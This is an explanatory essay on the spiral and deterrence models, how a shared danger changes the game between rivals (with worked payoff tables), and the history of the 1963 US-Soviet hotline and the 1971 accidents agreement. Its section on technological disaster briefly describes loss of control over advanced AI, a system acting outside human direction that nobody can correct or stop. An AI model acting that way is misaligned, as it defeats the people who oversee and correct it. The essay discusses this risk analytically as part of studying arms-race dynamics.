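# How a shared danger changes spiral and deterrence dynamics between rival states

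## What are the spiral and deterrence models, and what is a shared danger?

The spiral and deterrence models are two accounts of how rival states end up at war. They disagree on whether a government that fears a rival should threaten it or try to calm it. Both models deal with what two states fear from each other. But rivals can also fear the same thing, such as a war that neither chose, a technology that its builders can no longer control, an epidemic, or a third country with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union lived with several such dangers during the Cold War, and the United States and China now both say they fear losing control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Fearing the same thing does not obviously make two states fear each other less.

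### Threats or concessions

The political scientist Robert Jervis compared the two models in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and restated them in *War and Misperception* (1988). In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each wrongly believes that the other endangers its vital interests. Each relies on threats to keep the peace, which the other takes as proof of hostility and answers with threats of its own, so neither tries conciliation. In the deterrence model, one state really is an aggressor, and war comes because it doubts that its opponents will fight. The opponents may encourage this doubt by offering a compromise, which the aggressor takes for weakness. Jervis calls these the World War I and World War II models, but warns that neither war fits its model very well. In his view, Hitler would have fought even if he had judged Britain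 and France correctly, and Germany would probably have gone to war in 1914 even knowing that it faced Britain, France and Russia together.

The MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) explains when to use punishment and when to use concessions. In a spiral, punishment frightens or angers the other side into wider aims, and the punisher decides that the punishment was too mild, so conciliation is safer. An aggressor, however, takes a concession as a sign that threats work. It demands more, and when the conceding state finally refuses, the aggressor does not believe it and goes too far. A government that misjudges which situation it faces therefore brings on the war it wanted to avoid.

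Telling the two situations apart mostly means judging the rival. Jervis argues that followers of the two models disagree less about theory than about what a particular state wants. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout adds more specific conditions. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because it is only testing whether others have recognized it as one. Conceding to a strong state is riskier than conceding to a weak one, because the strong state will attribute the concession to its threats rather than to the justice of its claim. Some concessions also strengthen the recipient enough to let it take more later. Appeasement may be safer, however, with an aggressor that forgets its acts of aggression as soon as it commits them, and the handout gives the Germany of Kaiser Wilhelm II as an example.

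Rising hostility alone does not show that two states are in a spiral. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s, leading up to the American oil embargo and the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Jervis thinks the threats they exchanged mostly revealed an existing conflict, in which Japan would rather risk defeat than give up dominating China and the United States would rather fight than let Japan succeed.

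Still, Jervis judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own aims are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops moved towards the Yalu, the river between Korea and China, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that China would not intervene because it understood that the United States was no threat. When China did intervene, American leaders put this down to unremitting hostility. Threats are also easier to notice than friendly acts. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after World War II, for example, made little impression. Jervis bases his judgement on cases rather than a count, and he points out that historians study conflicts far more than peaceful relations, so the sample probably leans towards misreadings that went badly.

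### The security dilemma

A spiral can occur without anyone making a mistake. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. States have few protections like window bars, which make a householder safer without alarming the neighbours. Before World War I, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but whatever Britain intended, a navy that large could also raid Germany's coast, cut off its trade and isolate its colonies.

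Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare therefore distinguish spirals driven by misperception from "tragic" ones that arise from security competition alone. Better information can correct a misperception, but it helps much less when two states already see each other accurately and worry about the future, because, as Jervis notes, leaders who sincerely want peace cannot bind their successors to it.

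### Why reassurance is hard

The natural way out of a spiral is reassurance, which is action meant to convince a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. Brandon Yoder's *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026) contrasts reassurance with the more familiar practice of showing resolve. A state shows resolve to convince its rival that their aims clash and that it will fight, whereas it reassures to convince the rival that their aims are compatible.

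States cannot see each other's motives, and a hostile state has good reason to look friendly. Governments have sometimes asked a rival about its motives. Jervis recounts that the United States asked Stalin soon after World War II, and that British officials often discussed asking Hitler. Even reading the other side's telegrams would not settle the matter, because a government that knew its telegrams were being read could write them to mislead.

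Yoder identifies three further obstacles to reassurance. A state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well while it is weak, so its behaviour now is poor evidence of how it will behave later. The gestures most likely to convince a rival, such as cutting arms, tend to leave a state exposed, so even well-meaning states hold back. And the rival often cannot tell which issue a friendly act is about, or whether that issue matters. All three obstacles affect showing resolve less. Yoder concludes only that reassurance is harder, and others have shown that it can work in principle. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that it can succeed when trustworthy states will run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. An act that carries such a risk is a costly signal, one that a state with hostile aims would find too risky to imitate.

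AI is a hard case. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from powerful AI and wants to show that it would not use this advantage against another state's sovereignty. If it fails to convince the other state, that state may attack first. Yoder's point about growing power applies fully here, because the first state is promising how it will behave when nobody will be able to enforce the promise.

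Pauly (2025), in *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff*, calls reassurance and deterrence complementary. A threat to shoot someone unless they stop works only if it comes with a promise not to shoot if they do. Jervis wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about the rival was wrong, which means combining firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had worked out how to do this.

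### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express all this compactly. In the game below, two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and defection, which might mean building more weapons or cheating on an agreement. The payoffs come from Yoder and Haynes (2020), *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, with A's listed first in each cell.

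In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to defect while the other is restrained:

| | B is restrained | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by defecting (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 0, though each would have gotten 1 if both had shown restraint. Promises do not help in a single round, since each side would want to break them. Cooperation is more likely if the states expect to keep meeting indefinitely, because a state that defects today can lose the other's cooperation later.

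The assurance game, also called the stag hunt or trust dilemma, changes one thing. Mutual restraint is now the best result for both:

| | B is restrained | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A is restrained | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| A defects | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them could run off after a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, so he leaves only if he thinks another hunter is about to leave.

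Restraint is A's better choice only if A thinks B is likely enough to be restrained too. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be restrained. Restraint then gives A an expected payoff of 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1, and defection gives it *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. If being the only restrained party is worse, with a payoff of −5 instead of −1, the threshold rises to five sixths. A still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but it will now defect against a rival that it thinks is 80 per cent likely to cooperate. Jervis considers this fear of exploitation the strongest force behind the security dilemma.

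A real government does not know which table it is in. It knows its own preferences and has to guess the rival's. If a state with assurance-game preferences faces one with prisoner's-dilemma preferences, the only stable result is that both defect. If both have assurance-game preferences but doubt each other, they may defect anyway, and each will read the other's defection as confirmation. That is a spiral. (The tables capture less of the deterrence model, where an aggressor's beliefs about its opponent's resolve matter as much as its greed.)

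In theory, two well-meaning states can always escape costly competition by starting with an exchange of moderate importance and working up. Yoder and Haynes tested this with people in a laboratory. Moderate first stakes helped, as expected, but subjects cooperated much less often than the theory predicts. Well-meaning pairs still frequently ended up in costly competition, and low trust at the start did lasting damage that the theory does not allow for. Foreign ministries may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but there is little reason to expect them to be more trusting.

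### Three kinds of shared danger

A shared danger is a harm that would fall on both rivals and that neither wants. One example is accidental war, which starts from a malfunction, an unauthorised act or a misread event rather than a decision to attack. In November 1979, screens at the American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Jervis mentions another way accidental war could start, in which leaders in a crisis give local commanders the authority to fire nuclear weapons and then find it hard to keep control.

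In a technological disaster, a technology itself harms both rivals, whichever of them caused it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines a current example, in which two states decide whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. One risk is loss of control, in which a system acts outside human direction and nobody can reliably correct or stop it. Such a disaster would be large enough to spread beyond the country that built the system.

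An outside threat comes from beyond the two rivals, such as a pathogen or another state acquiring nuclear weapons. Jervis gives an older example in which Britain and France, after Hitler's rise, each felt safer when the other added to its arms, the reverse of the security dilemma. Britain and France were hardly enemies by then, so the case shows that the effect exists but gives little evidence about whether it could overcome a bitter rivalry.

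These dangers differ in who causes the harm. An accidental war comes from the rivals' own forces, which are on alert because of the rivalry. A technological disaster comes from whoever builds the technology carelessly, possibly because they are competing. An outside threat comes from neither rival, although each may suspect the other of releasing it or helping it spread.

Shared dangers also differ in what one state can do alone. A government can put better locks on its own missiles, but it cannot repair its rival's radar, which is part of the case for direct links such as the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. A state that stops work on a dangerous technology gives up the benefits and still suffers if its rival's project goes wrong. One powerful state can sometimes do a good deal by itself against an outside threat, for instance by paying for vaccines or pressing an ally not to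 build nuclear weapons. Its rival is then tempted to leave the work to it.

Perhaps the most important difference is whether a state can profit from the danger. Nobody gains from an accidental nuclear war, but a state can gain from the fear of one by pushing a crisis towards war until its opponent backs down, a tactic known as brinkmanship. Nobody gains from a technological disaster either, but taking the risks that lead to one may win the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats a "safe loss", in which the rival wins and no disaster happens, as a separate outcome. A government that fears a safe loss almost as much as a catastrophe has little reason to slow down. Outside threats are the easiest to exploit, because they seldom hit both sides equally. In August 1939, while Britain and France were seeking Soviet help against Hitler, the Soviet Union signed a pact with him.

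So a shared fear does not determine which game the rivals are playing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* builds on work by Katzke and Futerman, and separately by Young, who argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma, in which restraint is the only sound course for a rational state because racing raises the risk of both great-power war and loss of control. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, includes a contrasting case. A defence minister is negotiating limits on autonomous weapons with the country's main rival, and the public fears both falling behind and unleashing something nobody can control. The minister's best outcome is still to build while the rival holds back. The scenario is invented and proves nothing about real ministers, but it is coherent, so a shared fear does not necessarily imply a shared interest in restraint. Even where the fear does make restraint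 the best outcome for both, each state has to believe that the other is also afraid, and it has to learn this from a rival it does not trust.

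## How does a shared danger change the case for restraint?

A shared danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which both rivals hold back. Whether it does depends less on how large the danger is than on how much each state adds to it by competing. The example below uses arbitrary numbers to show why.

### A worked illustration

Two states each choose between restraint and racing, which means developing a technology as fast as possible. Each gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gets 1 more by racing whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0).

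Now suppose that racing can cause a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20, and that the chance of it is 0.1 whether one state races or both do. The expected loss is 0.1 × 20, or 2, which is subtracted from every payoff except the one for mutual restraint. A lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if both states held back, so neither state wants to start a race. But a state whose rival is already racing gets −1 by joining in and −2 by holding back. The game is now an assurance game, in which mutual racing is still an equilibrium. Two states that both understand the danger may each keep racing because stopping alone would be worse.

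Suppose instead that the chance rises to 0.2 when both race. Each state now gets −3 if both race, while a state that holds back against a racing rival still gets −2. Each state therefore does best by holding back, whatever its rival does.

Whether a state should hold back depends on how much risk its own racing adds, not on the total risk. Leaving the disaster aside, racing is always worth 1 more than restraint, so a state should hold back if its racing adds more than 0.05 to the chance of disaster (0.05 × 20 = 1). If the first racer creates a 0.5 chance of disaster and the second adds nothing, the second state still does better by racing, with −9 instead of −10. A government can therefore expect a race to end badly and still see no reason to drop out. If the first racer creates a chance of 0.06 and the second raises it to 0.12, each state does better by holding back, whatever the other does,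 although the total risk is far smaller. A danger that exists whether or not anyone races, such as a natural epidemic, lowers all four payoffs equally and leaves the prisoner's dilemma intact, unless the two states can reduce the danger by working together.

Suppose instead that the disaster can happen only if both states race, again with a chance of 0.1. This might describe two military forces on alert, each liable to misread the other. A state that races alone still gets 4 and its rival still gets 0, but if both race, each gets −1. Each state now wants to race if its rival holds back, and to hold back if its rival races. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

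| Chance of disaster if one races | Chance if both race | Both restrained | Racing alone | Restrained alone | Both racing | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 | Assurance game |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −3 | Restraint always best |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | Chicken |

Which row fits a real technology depends on how its accidents happen. If two projects each have an independent 0.1 chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 0.19, and restraint is always best. If the danger comes from the first system to cross some threshold, and the rival will cross it anyway, a second racer may add almost no danger. Formal race models extend this analysis by letting states choose how much safety to trade for speed.

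### The cost of being the only one to stop

Jervis argues that states in a security dilemma are more likely to cooperate if they gain more from mutual cooperation, lose less when exploited, gain less from exploiting the other side, lose more from mutual defection, or have more reason to expect the other side to cooperate. A shared danger changes several of these conditions at once, and only some of the changes favor cooperation. It makes mutual racing worse and, if one racer is enough to cause the disaster, it makes racing alone less attractive too. But it also makes holding back alone worse, because the state that does so loses the race and may suffer the disaster as well.

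In Jervis's view, the best situation is one where a state loses little if the other side cheats but a lot if cooperation collapses. Such a state can wait to see what its rival does. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today cannot wait, so he goes after the rabbit even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about whether the United States could safely wait. Opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Advocates replied that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A shared horror of the weapon would not have settled the argument, because the two camps disagreed about how dangerous it would be to come second.

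Governments may also fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. It never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. A danger that frightens both sides might at least lead them to consider that option, though this is a guess.

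In the illustration, the shared danger also changes the role of trust. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a state races whatever it expects its rival to do. Once the danger has turned the game into an assurance game, two states may keep racing solely because they doubt each other's restraint.

### When fear raises the risk

The illustration treats the chance of disaster as fixed, but in the case of accidental war, fear can raise that chance. The economist Thomas Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could end up fighting because each feared the other would attack out of fear. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

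Schelling (1980) found in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960) that a small initial fear doesn't grow with every round of "he thinks that I think", at least for calm players who know the risks. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has a known probability *P* of attacking irrationally or by mistake. Holding back against such a rival yields (1 − *P*) − 0.5*P*, and attacking yields 0.5(1 − *P*), so holding back is better as long as *P* is below one half. If *P* is 0.2 for both, they hold back, and knowing about each other's worries adds no further danger. If either side's *P* is above one half, that risk is enough by itself to make both attack at once.

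Fear escalates again if the players are nervous. A frightened householder is more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar and makes him more likely to shoot, which frightens the householder more. Rational governments can fall into the same spiral through their warning systems. A warning system may miss a real attack or report a seagull as a bomber, and for a given budget, reducing one error means accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will usually choose to risk more false alarms. This puts its rival in greater danger of being attacked by mistake, which gives the rival reason to risk more false alarms too.

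Schelling shows that the two sides end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be safer if both made their warning systems less quick to raise an alarm, but neither can check that the other has done so, because much depends on private instructions about how long to wait and what to believe. He suggests changes the other side can see, such as forces less capable of surprise or better detection equipment. A rich state might even pay to improve its rival's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, since otherwise they can't do business. Some improvements backfire, however, because they change the trade-off so that each side accepts more false alarms.

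A shared danger gives a state a reason to reassure even a rival it expects to keep competing with. In Schelling's view, a government that isn't planning a surprise attack should want its rival to see this for itself. Jervis gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Nikita Khrushchev offered to withdraw Soviet missiles from Cuba, he also stressed to President Kennedy that the Soviet Union understood it could not successfully attack the United States, so Kennedy had no need to strike first.

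### Risk as a means of pressure

A state can also use the fear of an accident against its rival. If two people are in a boat and one threatens to drown them both unless the other rows, the threat is hard to believe. But he can start rocking the boat, which might tip it over even if he doesn't want to drown. In Schelling's account of brinkmanship, a government deliberately takes part in something that may get out of control, so that the rival has to give way to make the risk stop. The government doesn't have to convince its rival that it would choose a disaster for both of them, because the disaster could happen by chance. Schelling compares the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, on which two people roped together may fall even though both are trying not to.

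Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats such a crisis as an auction in which states bid with risk instead of money. The state willing to hold out longer wins, but both run the risk that has built up by the time the other quits. A state's resolve is the largest risk of disaster it would accept in order to prevail. If a state values winning at *w*, backing down at −*s* and disaster at −*d*, then running a risk *r* is worthwhile as long as *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* is at least −*s*. Its resolve is therefore (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

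Making the shared disaster worse reduces the risk that either state will run in this contest, but the state that cares more about the dispute keeps its advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one state values winning at 4, backing down at −1 and disaster at −46. It would accept a risk of disaster of up to 5/50, or 10 per cent. A rival that values winning at only 1, and the other outcomes the same way, would accept up to 2/47, or about 4 per cent. If disaster becomes roughly twice as bad, at −96 for each state, these limits fall to 5 per cent and about 2 per cent.

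In Powell's model, no crisis occurs if both states know which of them has more resolve, because the less resolute one would run a risk and still lose. Crises happen when each thinks it may be the more resolute, and they don't require reckless leaders. In one of Powell's numerical cases, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 per cent then runs about a 1.5 per cent risk of disaster. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis as consistent with the model. Trachtenberg found that leading officials thought nuclear war could come without anyone deciding to start one, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

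The model leaves out human emotion, which *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* identifies as a source of chance that can affect bargaining in ways rational models don't predict. It also lets states choose only how long to hold on, not how much force to use. In a later model, Powell adds a trade-off between military power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force the more likely the defender is to have greater resolve. So the risk may limit the violence of a dispute without ending it. It may also lead states to arm more. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram finds that deterrence may require larger conventional forces once a model includes the chance of accidental nuclear escalation.

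Powell thinks brinkmanship can occur when both states consider some outcome worse than giving in, and their efforts to get their way make that outcome more likely. Many shared dangers meet the first condition, but fewer meet the second. A military crisis does, and a technology race might, if speeding up visibly raised the risk and the rival could end it by conceding. A natural epidemic mostly doesn't, because a government can't make it more or less severe to suit its demands.

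Jervis adds that a state can exploit a rival's need for cooperation as well as its fear of disaster. Charles de Gaulle got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners valued too much to lose. In the 1840s the understanding between Britain and France collapsed partly because leaders in each country thought the other needed it too much to end it. A government that shows how badly it wants an agreement makes its restraint look more credible, but it also invites its rival to ask for something in return.

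### Which dangers need policing?

The political scientist Arthur Stein distinguishes two problems that can lead states to give up acting independently. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, each state pursues its own advantage and both end up with less than they could have had. In a dilemma of common aversions, both want to avoid the same outcome but may disagree about how to avoid it. For example, two drivers who reach a crossing at the same moment both want to avoid a crash, but neither wants to be the one who waits.

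Drivers at an intersection need only a convention, such as giving way to the car on the right. Once everybody expects it, a driver who ignores it mainly endangers himself. International air traffic control has a similar convention, which makes English available whenever a pilot and a controller share no other language. Arms agreements such as those from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union are harder to sustain, because each side can gain by cheating in secret. They have to define cheating and provide ways to detect it.

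Many shared dangers are not common aversions. Stein's example is overfishing. Every country wants to avoid an empty sea, but the worst result for each is to hold back while the others empty it. Overfishing is therefore a dilemma of common interests, and an agreement to prevent it needs monitoring. In the assurance game in the table, holding back alone is likewise worse than racing together (−2 versus −1). Its players have no reason to cheat if they trust each other, but each needs good evidence that the other has stopped.

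In Chicken, disaster is the worst result for both players. Stein thinks they can avoid it by agreeing on who gives way or by agreeing that both will hold back. The first solution may favour the stronger side, like a traffic rule that always lets Cadillacs go before Volkswagens. The second still requires policing, because each player would like to go ahead once it is sure the other will hold back. Two states that fear an accidental war may therefore find it fairly easy to agree on common signals but much harder to agree on keeping forces off alert.

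### Cooperating without learning motives

If the rivals do cooperate, each may hope this shows that the other is less hostile than it feared. On Kydd's account, the hope is justified if cooperating was a costly signal, one too risky for a hostile state to send. A standard example is Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal of Soviet forces from Afghanistan and eastern Europe, which gave up positions that a Soviet leader with aggressive plans would have wanted to keep.

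Cooperation against a shared danger may fail this test. A hostile state also wants to avoid being destroyed in an accidental war, so it may help prevent one for the same reasons as a friendly state. If so, its cooperation reveals little about its motives. This is an inference from Kydd's result, and simple probability supports it. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and that a friendly rival would certainly join an accident-prevention scheme. If a hostile rival would also certainly join, then after the rival joins, the government should still put the probability that it is friendly at 50 per cent. That probability rises only to about 53 per cent if a hostile rival would join nine times out of ten, but to 83 per cent if it would join one time in five.

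The race in the table where restraint is always best has the same problem. A state that values winning alone at 4 holds back, but so does a greedier one that values it at 4.9, because the expected loss from disaster lowers that to 2.9, still less than the 3 from mutual restraint. The two would behave differently if someone found a way to make the technology safe. Each rival's motives would then matter again, and neither side would have learned much about the other's.

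A shared danger may therefore make cooperation easier without making reassurance easier, and that may be enough to avoid the disaster. A state deciding whether to hold back has to predict what its rival will do, and sometimes it can do so just by knowing that the rival fears the disaster, without knowing what else the rival wants. Schelling (2005) makes a related point in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, arguing that safeguards against surprise attack are compatible with a national military policy and that a government can work on them with its enemies while still treating them as enemies.

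A rival's refusal to cooperate may be more revealing than its agreement. If almost any state that believed in the danger would cooperate, a refusal suggests that the rival either doesn't believe in it or wants very badly to win. These possibilities call for different responses, and a government can't tell from the refusal alone which one it faces.

Some forms of cooperation could still serve as costly signals. A state that opens its bases to inspectors, or visibly gives up the ability to launch a surprise attack, takes a risk that a state planning such an attack would find much harder to accept. The rival learns about the state's intentions from its willingness to take that risk, and would learn much the same without a shared danger. The danger can even make the gesture harder to interpret, because it gives the state a selfish reason to cooperate.

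## What did the 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement achieve?

The 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement involved hardly any risk of that kind. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals and later promised to warn each other about nuclear accidents, but they gave up no weapons and let in no inspectors. They gained a quick way to explain themselves to a rival that expected the worst of them. Declassified messages show fairly well what they used it for.

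### How the hotline came about

Both governments worried about accidental war for years before they acted together to prevent it. The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and in 1958 experts from both blocs discussed the subject in Geneva without reaching any conclusion. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) reports that a proposal for a direct link between leaders also failed in 1958. By July 1962 each side had included better communications between heads of government in its own draft treaty on general disarmament. But the Soviet Union offered such measures only as part of its whole programme, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. An idea that both sides supported therefore had to wait for a disarmament treaty that was not close to agreement.

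During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but their messages went through ordinary diplomatic channels and sometimes took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy's advisers had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow meant. On 12 December the United States gave the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva a working paper on preventing war caused by "accident, miscalculation, or failure of communication". It proposed several measures, including a direct link, that governments could adopt together or one at a time. The Soviet Union accepted the link on 5 April 1963, which surprised Washington. On 20 June the two sides signed what Miller calls their first bilateral arms control agreement, and the line opened on 30 August.

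A shared fear of accidents had not been enough to produce the hotline agreement in the summer of 1962. By the following spring, both leaderships had learned from the Cuban missile crisis how dangerous slow messages could be, and the American paper let Moscow accept the hotline without settling anything else. It is hard to say which change mattered more.

### A teleprinter in the Pentagon

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters, despite the popular image of a red telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the governments chose text because phone calls would have depended on hurried interpreters, while written messages gave leaders time to read and think. The first American test message was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", which uses every letter and number on the machine. Moscow replied with a test in Russian.

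Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) for the two governments and agreed on an annex with the technical details. Messages travelled by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the operators' service traffic and took over if the cable failed. Each side wrote in its own language, so each gave the other four sets of teleprinters that printed the sender's alphabet. The United States also sold the Soviet Union the encoding machines for the Moscow end, much as Schelling's businessman buys his distrusted partner a padlock. Each government prepared the coding tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other's embassy. The two governments split the cost of the cable roughly equally.

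By the late 1970s the American side of the hotline had three terminals, in the Pentagon, the White House and an alternate command centre in Maryland. The Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a secret paper for the White House, estimated that a message of two or three sentences could leave for Moscow within five minutes. Translating an incoming message had usually taken about ten minutes. The operators in the two capitals worked together every hour, and the Pentagon thought they had developed a professional rapport. The hotline gained satellite circuits in 1978, fax machines in 1986 and email in 2008.

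The memorandum reserved the line for emergencies but didn't define them. The United States had argued in its working paper against listing every situation in advance. It suggested only that the line might be used in a military crisis that threatened one of the two states and moved too fast for normal diplomacy. This left each leader free to decide what counted as an emergency and what to say in one.

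### The agreement of 1971

The accidents agreement grew out of the SALT arms talks. In the early sessions the delegations found that they had similar worries about accidental war, and they set up two working groups alongside the main negotiation. One dealt with exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other with improving the hotline. (The Soviet side also proposed joint action against a third nuclear power, but the Americans refused.) Both groups had settled the main points by the summer of 1971, while the talks on limiting weapons continued, and the governments signed both agreements on 30 September.

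The text in the State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) is short. The first six of its nine articles contain the substance:

| Article | What each government promised | What it could still decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Which improvements it "deems necessary" |
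| 2 | To report at once any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, and to try to make its own weapon harmless | Whether the incident could create a risk of nuclear war |
| 3 | To report at once if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if something seemed to be interfering with those systems | Whether this could create a risk of nuclear war |
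| 4 | To announce planned missile launches that would go beyond its own territory towards the other country | How far in advance to announce them |
| 5 | To act in other unexplained nuclear incidents so that the other side was less likely to misread it | Whether to send or request information |
| 6 | To use the hotline for urgent messages | Which channel to use for everything else |

The remaining articles provide for consultations, set no end date and bring the agreement into force on signature.

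The agreement was easy to sign because it has no inspections, arms limits or penalties. The rivals didn't have to reveal how their safeguards worked or agree on whose were worse, and neither would fall behind militarily if the other broke its word. A government also has a selfish reason to report its own accident, because otherwise the other side may retaliate by mistake. Much of the agreement therefore needs little policing, like Stein's rule for drivers at a crossing. Article 4 contains the most definite promise and one of the easier ones to check, since a state with good radar or satellites can see an unannounced launch for itself.

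A government might still prefer to keep quiet, because reporting an accident is embarrassing and reporting an unidentified object shows the rival something about what its radar can detect. Articles 2 and 3 make it easy to stay silent, because the government that has the information also judges whether the danger is serious enough to report.

The two sides took the agreement seriously enough to prepare for using it. In September 1976 they signed a protocol that shortened six kinds of warning to the code word "ATOM" and a three-digit number. ATOM 111 meant an accident with a possible nuclear detonation, 222 meant unidentified objects on a warning system, 333 meant interference with such a system, and 444 meant that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone off course. After an unexplained nuclear incident, a government could send 555 to ask for an explanation or 666 to offer one. Each capital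 held the full text of every message, so an operator could send just the code and leave the details for later. A government that received a 222, 333 or 555 had to send back relevant information urgently. The protocol seems to have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

### Twenty messages in June 1967

For nearly four years the line carried little of importance. The Arms Control Association dates the line's first use to Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line* mentions only annual New Year greetings. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the events of 5 June 1967 identifies a message that morning from the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, as the first substantive one. War had just broken out between Israel, which was friendly with the United States, and Arab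 states that the Soviet Union armed. President Johnson answered within about an hour. In *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, he said that all great states had a duty to end the fighting quickly and that the United States was working for this in the UN Security Council.

The two leaders exchanged about twenty messages in six days. Johnson used some of them to explain American fleet movements in the Mediterranean that Moscow might have taken for intervention. In the clearest case, on 8 June, Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson told Kosygin that an American carrier was sending aircraft only to investigate. Without that message, a Soviet commander watching the planes take off could have taken them for a hostile move. The hotline's designers had meant it to prevent almost exactly this kind of misunderstanding.

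The White House judged Kosygin's intentions from secret intelligence as well as from his messages. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow drew on that intelligence in a memorandum reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. He suggested that Kosygin had considered sending more aircraft to Egypt, but was reluctant and hoped a ceasefire would spare him the decision. Johnson could learn more from this intelligence than from a friendly message, because Kosygin had not meant him to see it.

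The tone changed on 10 June, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria. Johnson had passed on assurances that the fighting there was ending, and Kosygin replied that they were "not borne out". He wrote that unless Israel stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take action, including military action, that might "bring us into a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis then eased, at least partly because Israel had finished taking the Golan Heights and was ready to stop.

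The hotline had carried reassurance on Thursday, but on Saturday Kosygin used it for brinkmanship. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. However, Kosygin could have sent the same threat through his ambassador, and a slower threat would not obviously have been safer. Miller also cites research by Eszter Simon and Agnes Simon, who found that the leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it arrived too slowly to keep up with the hotline. The Simons also point out that nobody used the line in the tense weeks before the war, when it might have helped to prevent the fighting.

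### Using the line for pressure

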